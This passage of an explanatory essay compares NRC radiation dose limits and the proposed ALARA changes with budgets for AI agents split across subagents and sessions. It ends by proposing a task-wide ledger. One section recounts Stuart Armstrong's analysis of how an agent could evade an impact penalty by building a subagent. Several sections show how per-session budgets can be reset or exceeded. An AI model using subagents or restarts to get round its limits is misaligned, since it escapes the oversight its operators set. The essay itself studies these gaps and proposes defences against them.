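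This part of the proposal takes account of collective dose, but its main effect is to set the point at which a plant may stop reducing it. A plant can decline a measure that costs more than $5,200 per person-rem and let workers receive the dose, as long as each worker stays within the limits. The draft regulation does not expressly require a plant to adopt a measure that costs less.

Suppose shielding would cost $100,000 and avoid 15 person-rem. The avoided dose is worth 15 × $5,200 = $78,000, so the shielding fails the test. It would pass if the plant valued each person-rem at more than about $6,700. The NRC reports that plants' own values vary widely and generally "significantly exceed" its figure, so a plant that switched to $5,200 could reject measures it now pays for. The NRC's figure is in 2014 dollars, and adjusting it for inflation would probably make this shielding pass.

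Hiring more workers doesn't reduce the collective dose and usually increases it, because the extra entries add exposure. It therefore fails the test at any price, yet the NRC lists "additional workers" beside shielding and robotics as a measure that plants could assess with this test. Plants hire extra workers because they must comply with the individual limit, whatever the cost.

The two cases can arise on the same job. Suppose the job involves 40 person-rem without the shielding and 25 with it, and the plant allows each worker 2 rem. Ignoring entry overhead, the job needs 20 workers without the shielding and 13 with it. Since the shielding fails the test, the plant can leave it out and hire seven more workers. Everyone stays within the limit, but the collective dose is 15 person-rem higher.

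The result could change if the plant subtracts the cost of those seven workers from the cost of the shielding. If hiring, training and monitoring each worker costs more than about $3,150, the shielding's net cost falls below $78,000 and it passes the test. The NRC's description of the test mentions only the cost of the measure, so the guidance will need to specify whether plants should count such savings.

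### Up to 10 rem in a year

The NRC also says that during maintenance, plants sometimes add shielding or "use additional workers to spread out the dose" so that nobody exceeds the annual limit. It objects that these measures can take more money and time than the risk justifies. It does not mention that the extra workers can increase the total dose.

The proposal would create a "planned occupational dose limit extension", which would let a worker use unused dose allowance from earlier years. US law already allows planned special exposures above the limit, but the NRC has received no report of one since it introduced them in 1991. The NRC thinks the paperwork deters plants, especially the need to establish a worker's lifetime dose.

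| | Planned special exposure (existing) | Planned extension (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Most in one year, including ordinary dose | 10 rem | 10 rem |
| Longer-term cap | 25 rem of special exposure in a lifetime | 25 rem from all work in the current and previous four years |
| Dose history the plant must check | Whole career | Current and previous four years |
| Intended use | Exceptional circumstances | Planned work that the plant can justify |

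To find a worker's allowance, the plant subtracts the worker's total dose over the current and previous four years from 25 rem. Someone who received 3 rem in each of the previous four years has 13 rem left, but could receive only 10 this year because of the annual ceiling. Someone who received 4.5 rem in each of those years could receive 7.

A person who has never worked with radiation has the full 25 rem available, so a new recruit aged 18 could receive 10 rem in the first year. The lifetime formula of the 1970s also gave newcomers in their mid-twenties a large reserve, but gave 18-year-olds none. If plants used extensions regularly, contractors would have a reason to prefer recruits with no recent dose, as they did when San Onofre was hiring jumpers.

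The cap of 25 rem over five years is also looser than it looks, because the draft applies it only when a plant authorises an extension and does not count dose from an extension against the ordinary annual limit in later years. A worker could apparently receive 10 rem in each of the first two years through extensions and then 5 rem in each of the next three under the ordinary limit, for a total of 35 rem (350 mSv). The current annual limit allows at most 25 rem over the same period. The worker would need some years with lower doses before getting another extension.

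As with a planned special exposure, the plant must authorise an extension in writing beforehand and tell the worker the expected dose and the risks. If the worker's employer is a different company, it must also authorise the extension. Minors and women who have declared a pregnancy are not eligible. The listed conditions do not include the worker's agreement.

Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University and a member of the ICRP, told Nuclear News (*A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, 2026) that exceeding 5 rem in a year did not necessarily worry her on its own. She objected to allowing it without considering lifetime exposure. She also feared that employers might reward workers for accepting higher doses, which would make it harder to tell whether they had consented freely. A jumper who normally has to stop after three or four jobs in a year would have a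 financial reason to accept a higher dose.

### How changing the limit changes the total

With a higher limit, a job needs fewer workers, so less of their combined dose comes from getting in and out. The next table shows the effect at two levels of entry overhead for the hypothetical steam generator repair used earlier, in which the work itself accounts for 1,000 mSv.

| Allowance per worker | Workers and collective dose, 1 mSv overhead | Workers and collective dose, 5 mSv overhead |
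|---|---|---|
| 20 mSv | 53 workers, 1,053 mSv | 67 workers, 1,335 mSv |
| 50 mSv | 21 workers, 1,021 mSv | 23 workers, 1,115 mSv |
| 100 mSv | 11 workers, 1,011 mSv | 11 workers, 1,055 mSv |

Raising the allowance from 50 to 100 mSv lowers the collective dose by 1% in the first case and 5% in the second. At 5% per sievert, each worker's added risk of fatal cancer rises from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 200.

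An extension can reduce collective dose by more if skilled workers are scarce. Suppose ten specialists could do a job with 600 mSv of work, and entry adds 1 mSv per worker. Under a limit of 50 mSv, the ten can do only 490 mSv of the work. Less experienced people have to do the remaining 110 mSv, and if they take 50% longer, they receive 165 mSv. This requires four of them, so the collective dose, including 14 mSv from entry, is 490 + 165 + 14 = 669 mSv. With an extension, the ten specialists could finish the job themselves at 61 mSv each, for a total of 610 mSv. That is 9% less, although all ten would exceed the ordinary limit.

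The same arithmetic applies in reverse when a regulator lowers the limit. In the table, cutting the allowance from 50 to 20 mSv raises the collective dose by 3% with the smaller overhead and by 20% with the larger one. The Atomic Energy Commission's 1975 warning that lower limits could increase the total dose is therefore right in principle, but it matters much more for jobs where workers already receive a substantial dose getting to the workplace. The warning also depends on the plant not responding to the tighter limit by shielding or cleaning the area first.

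The NRC has turned down a lower dose limit several times. In 1991 it kept the limit at 5 rem a year, citing its regulatory experience, although the ICRP was moving to an average of 2 rem. In 2012 the commissioners rejected a staff recommendation to prepare the case for a reduction, but asked the staff to keep discussing other ways to protect people at or near the limit. In 2014 the NRC invited comments on broader changes to its radiation rules and received 90 individual responses and about 3,000 form letters. Most opposed the changes, largely because commenters doubted that the safety benefits would justify the costs. The NRC ended work on the changes in 2016.

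The NRC has also refused to raise the ordinary limit. In 2021 it rejected petitions against LNT that sought an increase to 10 rem a year. The proposed extension would allow selected workers the same annual dose, under conditions the petitioners had not sought.

The extension would probably barely change the national total. The NRC says workers rarely approach even a small fraction of the limits, and some plants set their own limits well below the legal one. A plant that stops its workers at 2 rem would gain nothing from a legal limit of 10 rem unless it also raised its own limit. Dropping ALARA could affect every job, including the many in which nobody comes near 5 rem.

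### The dispute over the proposal

The NRC argues that plant operators have come to treat ALARA as an instruction to keep reducing doses without "a reasonable stopping point". "Reasonable" is open to interpretation, so operators who fear enforcement may adopt any available measure, even one that avoids very little dose. Inspectors may also apply the requirement inconsistently. The NRC considered clarifying what ALARA means but concluded that this would not solve the problem for long.

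The Nuclear Regulatory Commission said in *NRC Proposes Modernization of Radiation Protection Rules, Reaffirms Current Safety Standards* (2026) that the dose limits are well below levels associated with known health effects. This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 analysis the agency cites, which put any threshold for cancer at no more than a fifth of the annual limit.

Some health physicists support much of the change. Amir Bahadori of Kansas State University told Nuclear News that he approved of the ALARA principle but that people had "consistently misinterpreted" it. He found the proposal broadly consistent with current science but criticised the NRC for leaving out key studies that support LNT. Martinez favoured the graded approach but thought workers should get a personal dosimeter at 100 mrem a year instead of 500. She was also not convinced that the new system would be less subjective.

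*EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (Environmental Protection Network, 2026), from a group of former staff and appointees of the US Environmental Protection Agency, calls the changes "deeply flawed" and says the NRC should redo them entirely or abandon them. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) points out that people living near nuclear facilities could also receive higher doses. The proposal would raise the threshold for corrective action on radioactive releases from 10 to 25 mrem a year.

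The NRC estimates that the whole package would save the industry about $9.5 million a year, which Bahadori called "quite small" beside its operating costs. If a person-rem is valued at $5,200, collective dose would have to rise by about 1,830 person-rem a year to cancel the saving. That is a large increase, roughly equal to the collective dose of 35 US reactors in 2024. But Bahadori also expected that workers might demand more pay if their doses rose or if they came to see the job as riskier. Divided among the 59,338 people with a measurable dose at NRC licensees in 2024, the annual saving is about $160 each.

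## Budgets split across AI subagents and sessions

Dose spreading works because the law counts each worker's dose separately. Software limits on AI agents can have the same weakness. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by choosing an action, such as searching the web or editing a file, then reading the result and choosing again. It can hand parts of the task to other agents, called subagents, or continue the task in a new session. If each subagent or session has its own budget, all of them can stay within their limits while the total keeps growing.

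### How an agent divides a task

The main agent starts a subagent by writing a prompt that describes the job, and the software opens a separate conversation for the subagent. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* explains how this works in the company's toolkit for building agents on its Claude models. A subagent normally sees none of the main agent's conversation and sends back only its final message. Subagents can run at the same time and start their own subagents. By default, the toolkit allows three layers of subagents below the main agent and 20 subagents running at once.

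A session is a conversation with its stored history. When a task outlasts one session, a person or a program can resume that session or open a new one, which starts without the earlier history.

Several kinds of budget can apply to each agent. The limits below are hypothetical.

| Budget | Limit for each agent | What 20 agents can use |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes | 100,000 | 2 million |
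| Money | $5 | $100 |
| Tool calls, such as searches or commands | 50 | 1,000 |
| Permitted changes | 10 files | 200 files |
| Tolerated risk of serious harm | 0.1% | about 2% |

Software can easily count tokens, money and tool calls. Changes are harder to count fairly, because one edit may correct a spelling mistake and another may erase a customer database. No instrument measures risk the way a dosimeter measures radiation, so people have to estimate it from tests and past failures.

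Some restrictions do not add up in this way. If a developer gives 20 subagents permission to read files but not edit them, the 20 together still cannot edit anything.

### From 0.1% to 63%

If each session independently has a probability *p* of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one of *n* sessions does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.1%, the results are as follows.

| Sessions | Chance of at least one harmful session | Expected number of harmful sessions |
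|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 5 |

To keep the chance across 1,000 sessions at 1%, an operator would have to reduce the risk of each session to about 1 in 100,000.

Real sessions are probably not independent, because many run the same model with the same instructions. In the extreme case, either all 1,000 fail together or none does, so the chance of any harm is only 0.1%. The expected number of harmful sessions is one, the same as if the sessions were independent.

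Splitting a task does not necessarily make it riskier. One long session might have carried the same 63% risk, in which case splitting the task only makes the risk harder to see. Shorter sessions could be safer if errors build up as a conversation gets longer, or more dangerous if each new session is another chance to misunderstand the job.

Software can start another agent almost instantly, whereas nuclear plants were slowed down by having to find and train extra workers. *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a user's bug report about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user reported 632 log entries for session loops in one second and 248 sessions over two days. This used up a weekly allowance 20 to 50 times as fast as working with one agent.

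*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which various kinds of agents overran their budgets. Retries that cost a few cents each can add up to thousands of dollars if nothing limits the total. The catalogue includes only cases where something went wrong, so it cannot show how common such overruns are.

### What splitting costs

A subagent has to read its instructions and some background before it can contribute, and the main agent has to read its report. This overhead is like the entry overhead in a steam generator repair, and the same formula applies. Suppose a task needs 800,000 tokens of actual work and each subagent uses 20,000 to get started.

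| Limit per subagent | Subagents needed | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| 40,000 | 40 | 1,600,000 |
| 25,000 | 160 | 4,000,000 |

Lowering the limit on each subagent from 100,000 to 25,000 tokens quadruples the total.

Anthropic reported in June 2025 that its agents typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. This suggests that using several agents instead of one nearly quadrupled token use, although the figures do not compare the same tasks and people may have given the multi-agent systems harder ones.

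Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, using a single agent and four kinds of team. Each team had the same total step limit as the single agent, so each member had fewer steps. They measured overhead in turns and messages, not tokens. The last two columns show the change in average score compared with a single agent.

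| Type of team | Overhead | Financial analysis | Planning in a Minecraft-based game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents whose answers are joined together | 58% | +57% | −70% |
| Agents that debate with one another | 263% | +74.5% | −41.5% |
| Agents directed by a coordinator | 285% | +80.8% | −50.3% |
| A coordinator plus messages between agents | 515% | +73.1% | −39.1% |

Teams did well at financial analysis because their members could search different sources at the same time. In the planning game, each step depended on the one before. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although neither job needed its own agent.

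Coordination also affected how mistakes spread. By one of the researchers' measures, which estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and agents under a coordinator by a factor of 4.4. But teams failed at tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

These figures are a rough guide to other tasks. The researchers' statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, and newer AI models have since replaced the ones they tested.

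*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also reports that total token use kept growing with team size when teams of agents built applications, even though tokens per agent fell until a team had about eight members and then rose. Tokens per agent are therefore a poor guide to the total, just as average dose is a poor guide to collective dose.

### Whether subagents share the parent's budget

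Several agent products now have subagents share a budget. According to Docker's *Budget*, separate allowances would let a run with *N* subagents spend *N* times the limit, so agents assigned to the same budget share one limit. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a similar arrangement for agents that the company hosts, with one spending limit covering all the agents in a session.

Codex has an optional shared token budget. When it runs out, an agent can still finish the response it is producing, as the Codex developer rka-oai (2026) explained in *[codex] abort turns when rollout budgets expire (token budget 3/3)*. Vaughan calculates that ten agents using 2,000 tokens per response could together exceed the limit by 20,000 tokens. Anthropic's limit also allows requests in progress to finish. In a worked example from Avilla's *Budgets* (2026), a session with a limit of 10 cents stopped at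 12.

In OpenHands, an open-source agent framework, each subagent inherits the parent's spending limit as its own unless the subagent's definition sets a different one (ak684, 2026, *feat(task): enforce a per-run cost budget for agents and sub-agents*). In the developer's test, a subagent with a 5-cent limit stopped at just over 5 cents and reported the failure to its parent. The description of the change does not mention charging the subagent's spending to the parent as well. If the parent isn't charged, ten subagents that each inherit a $5 limit could spend $50 on top of what the parent spends.

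Even a shared budget usually resets at some point. Anthropic's *Track cost and usage* gives the rules for the company's toolkit, the Claude Agent SDK.

| Product | Do subagents share one budget? | What starts a fresh budget |
|---|---|---|
| Agents hosted by Anthropic | Yes | A new session |
| Claude Agent SDK | Yes | A new call to the toolkit, even one that resumes an old session, or a command that clears the conversation |
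| Docker | Yes, if they use the same named budget or a run-wide one | A new session |
| Codex | Yes, if the user turns the budget on | A new session |
| OpenHands | No, each has its own limit | A new subagent |

Starting new sessions can increase total spending as much as giving each subagent a separate allowance. Anthropic's customers can set up a deployment that starts sessions automatically, with a spending limit that applies to each session separately. A deployment with a $20 limit that starts a session every hour could spend $480 a day without any session exceeding its budget. Avilla notes that a session budget does not limit an organisation's daily spending, and that customers can set other limits at the organisation level.

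When a program resumes a session, the Claude Agent SDK restores the earlier spending and includes it in the reported total, but does not count it against the new call's limit. Restarting therefore resets the budget, although the SDK already has most of the information it would need to prevent this.

Some usage reports leave out subagents. In the Claude Agent SDK, one field counts only the main agent's tokens, while the total cost includes the subagents. *In SDK , sub agent token calculation*, a discussion on the support forum of the coding tool Cursor, reports that Cursor bills customers for subagents' tokens but leaves them out of the usage figures in its developer toolkit. A separate interface for administrators records those tokens under the parent agent's conversation.

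Limiting how many agents run at once does not solve the problem either. Codex allows six agents at once by default and only one layer of subagents, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. These limits slow spending, but new agents can replace those that finish. A program that runs 20 subagents at a time, for five minutes each, could run 240 in an hour.

### Side effects produced through a subagent

AI safety researchers discussed a theoretical version of this problem before most of these products existed. An impact penalty is a proposed safeguard that lowers an agent's reward for changing the world too much or gaining too much power over it. Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) shows how a penalty that measures only the agent's own power can miss what a subagent does.

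In Armstrong's example, a robot on a grid earns a reward for reaching a blue button. A red button stands for a kind of power the robot should not gain. The robot's penalty depends on how quickly it could reach the red button, compared with how quickly it could have if it had never moved.

A short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red button. The robot would incur a penalty there, so it takes a long detour. If it instead stays where it is, builds a second robot and sends that through the corridor, it incurs no penalty, because its own distance from the red button has not changed.

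The penalty still has some effect. If the first robot could order the second to press the red button, that would count as the first robot's own power, so the first robot avoids the penalty only by giving up some control. In some cases the second robot also has to avoid pressing the button. The original rule was meant to keep the first robot from gaining a dangerous ability, while the weaker rule only keeps the second robot from using it.

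Another version of the penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the second robot is running, the first can do nothing indefinitely and receive no penalty, whatever the second does.

Armstrong found that subagents do not neutralise penalties for having too little power. Relative reachability, which aims to prevent side effects by keeping many states of the world within the agent's reach, is therefore less vulnerable to subagents than attainable utility preservation, the method in the robot example.

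One possible fix is to include the subagent's power in the penalty, but the designer would first have to define a subagent. Armstrong compares a robot with a fixed program to a boulder rolling past the red button. The first robot can cause effects through either one, but it makes no sense to ask where the boulder could go if it chose to turn.

Another repair is to look further ahead when comparing an action with doing nothing. If the penalty assumes the same behaviour throughout the comparison, the agent can no longer escape it completely by standing still. According to Armstrong, the penalty then works much like the version with the short corridor, which still misses power gained through a subagent.

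One commenter on the post considered dropping the comparison with doing nothing, but objected that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from getting better at the measured goal, because the penalty does not distinguish people from subagents. Another commenter disputed this.

Alex Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation and writes as TurnTrout, proposed penalising gains in the agent's ability to achieve its own main goal. He argued that this should rule out Armstrong's cases, because an agent cannot become better at that goal while appearing no better at it. But Armstrong also objected more broadly that if a penalty depends on what an agent could do in future, the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. Turner's penalty still depends on what the agent could do, so it does not clearly avoid this objection.

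The problem is easier in commercial software because the platform starts each subagent. It can record which agent requested the subagent and count the subagent's usage against both agents' budgets, without having to infer from behaviour what counts as a subagent. This covers model use, but not every later effect of the agents' work. If an agent installs a program that deletes old files every night, the deletions use no tokens and may continue after the session ends.

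### How Linux charges a family of processes

Operating systems have long had to account for programs that start other programs. On Linux, a running program is called a process, and it can create child processes. Some limits apply to each process separately. If a process is limited to 60 seconds of processor time, its children inherit the limit, but each child's count starts at zero, so ten children can use 600 seconds between them.

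Control groups, another Linux feature, count the resource use of a whole family of processes together. A child process normally starts in its parent's group, and one group can contain others. Memory that a process uses counts against its own group and every group above it. Suppose a group with a limit of 8 gigabytes contains two smaller groups, each with a limit of 5. One of them can use its full 5 gigabytes only while the other uses no more than 3, and starting more processes does not raise the limit of 8.

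Memory differs from a token budget or a dose limit because a process frees its memory when it ends, and another process can then use it. An AI system can count usage against the parent, as control groups do, but it also has to keep a cumulative total because spent tokens and money can't be recovered.

### A ledger for the whole task

The gaps in current products suggest five rules for limiting a whole task. None of the products compared above combines all of them.

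1. One ledger covers the task, including every subagent and session that works on it.
2. Each charge counts against the subagent's own account and every account above it. A subagent can have a lower limit of its own, but starting one never adds to the task's budget.
3. Before an agent acts, it reserves the most that the action could use. The ledger releases whatever is left over.
4. Restarting a session or clearing a conversation does not refill the budget.
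5. The task keeps the same identity in every session, much as a radiation passbook follows a worker from plant to plant.

Reserving tokens before each request prevents the overshoot that occurs in current products. Suppose a task has used 480,000 of its 500,000 tokens, and ten subagents are each about to make a request that could use 5,000. If the software checks only whether the budget has run out, it lets all ten proceed, and the total can reach 530,000. If it instead reserves 5,000 tokens for each request, four proceed and six wait. If those four use only 2,000 tokens each, the ledger releases the unused 12,000, enough for two more requests.

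The disadvantage is that agents sometimes wait for budget that goes unused. For tokens, a small overshoot may be preferable to the delay. An overshoot matters more when the budget limits the number of changes agents may make, because ten subagents that each delete a record after the limit is reached will have deleted ten records too many.

Someone other than the agent has to decide when a new task begins. If every session counts as a new task, the ledger restarts at zero each time and limits only that session. A further limit on the customer or organisation would cover work that spans several tasks.

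The ledger also needs a rule for costs that cannot be measured. Docker treats a model with no known price as free and displays a warning, so a spending limit does not restrict that model's use. Anthropic refuses to start a session with a budget if any model in the session has no list price. Refusing is safer when the limit is meant to be firm.

When subagents share one budget, a faulty subagent can use it all up and stop the others. Separate limits within the shared budget prevent this. Docker lets developers combine a budget for the whole run with smaller ones for particular agents.

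In principle, the same ledger could track risk. A task with a risk budget of 1% could run ten sessions at 0.1% each. If the estimate for each session is right, adding the risks never understates the chance of at least one harmful session, even if the sessions are not independent. The sum becomes too cautious when there are many sessions. A thousand sessions at 0.1% add up to 100%, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one harmful session is about 63%.

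### Limits of the comparison with radiation

Dividing a budget among radiation workers involves similar arithmetic to dividing one among AI agents, but the individual limits exist for different reasons. This comparison is an inference from how the two kinds of limit work, not a finding from research on AI agents.

A radiation dose harms the worker whose account records it, so a personal limit protects somebody even when the collective dose stays the same.

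An AI agent's side effects fall on other people, such as a customer whose records it deletes. The customer loses 1,000 records whether one agent deletes them all or 100 subagents delete ten each, so spreading the deletions more evenly among subagents benefits nobody. A limit that protects the customer has to cover all changes to their records, whichever agents make them.

Limits on each agent still help because they reduce the damage from a single failure. If one of 100 subagents misreads its instructions, a limit of ten deletions keeps the loss to ten records. The protection is much weaker if all 100 receive the same faulty instruction, because together they can delete 1,000 records while each stays within its limit.

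Agents' side effects are also harder to add up than doses. Under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, each extra millisievert adds the same risk. Deleting one copy of a file may do no harm while another exists, but deleting the last one can be serious. If a file has two copies, two subagents could each delete one, both within their limits, and the file would be gone. Counting deletions would not detect this, so the software would also have to check whether another copy remained before allowing the second deletion.
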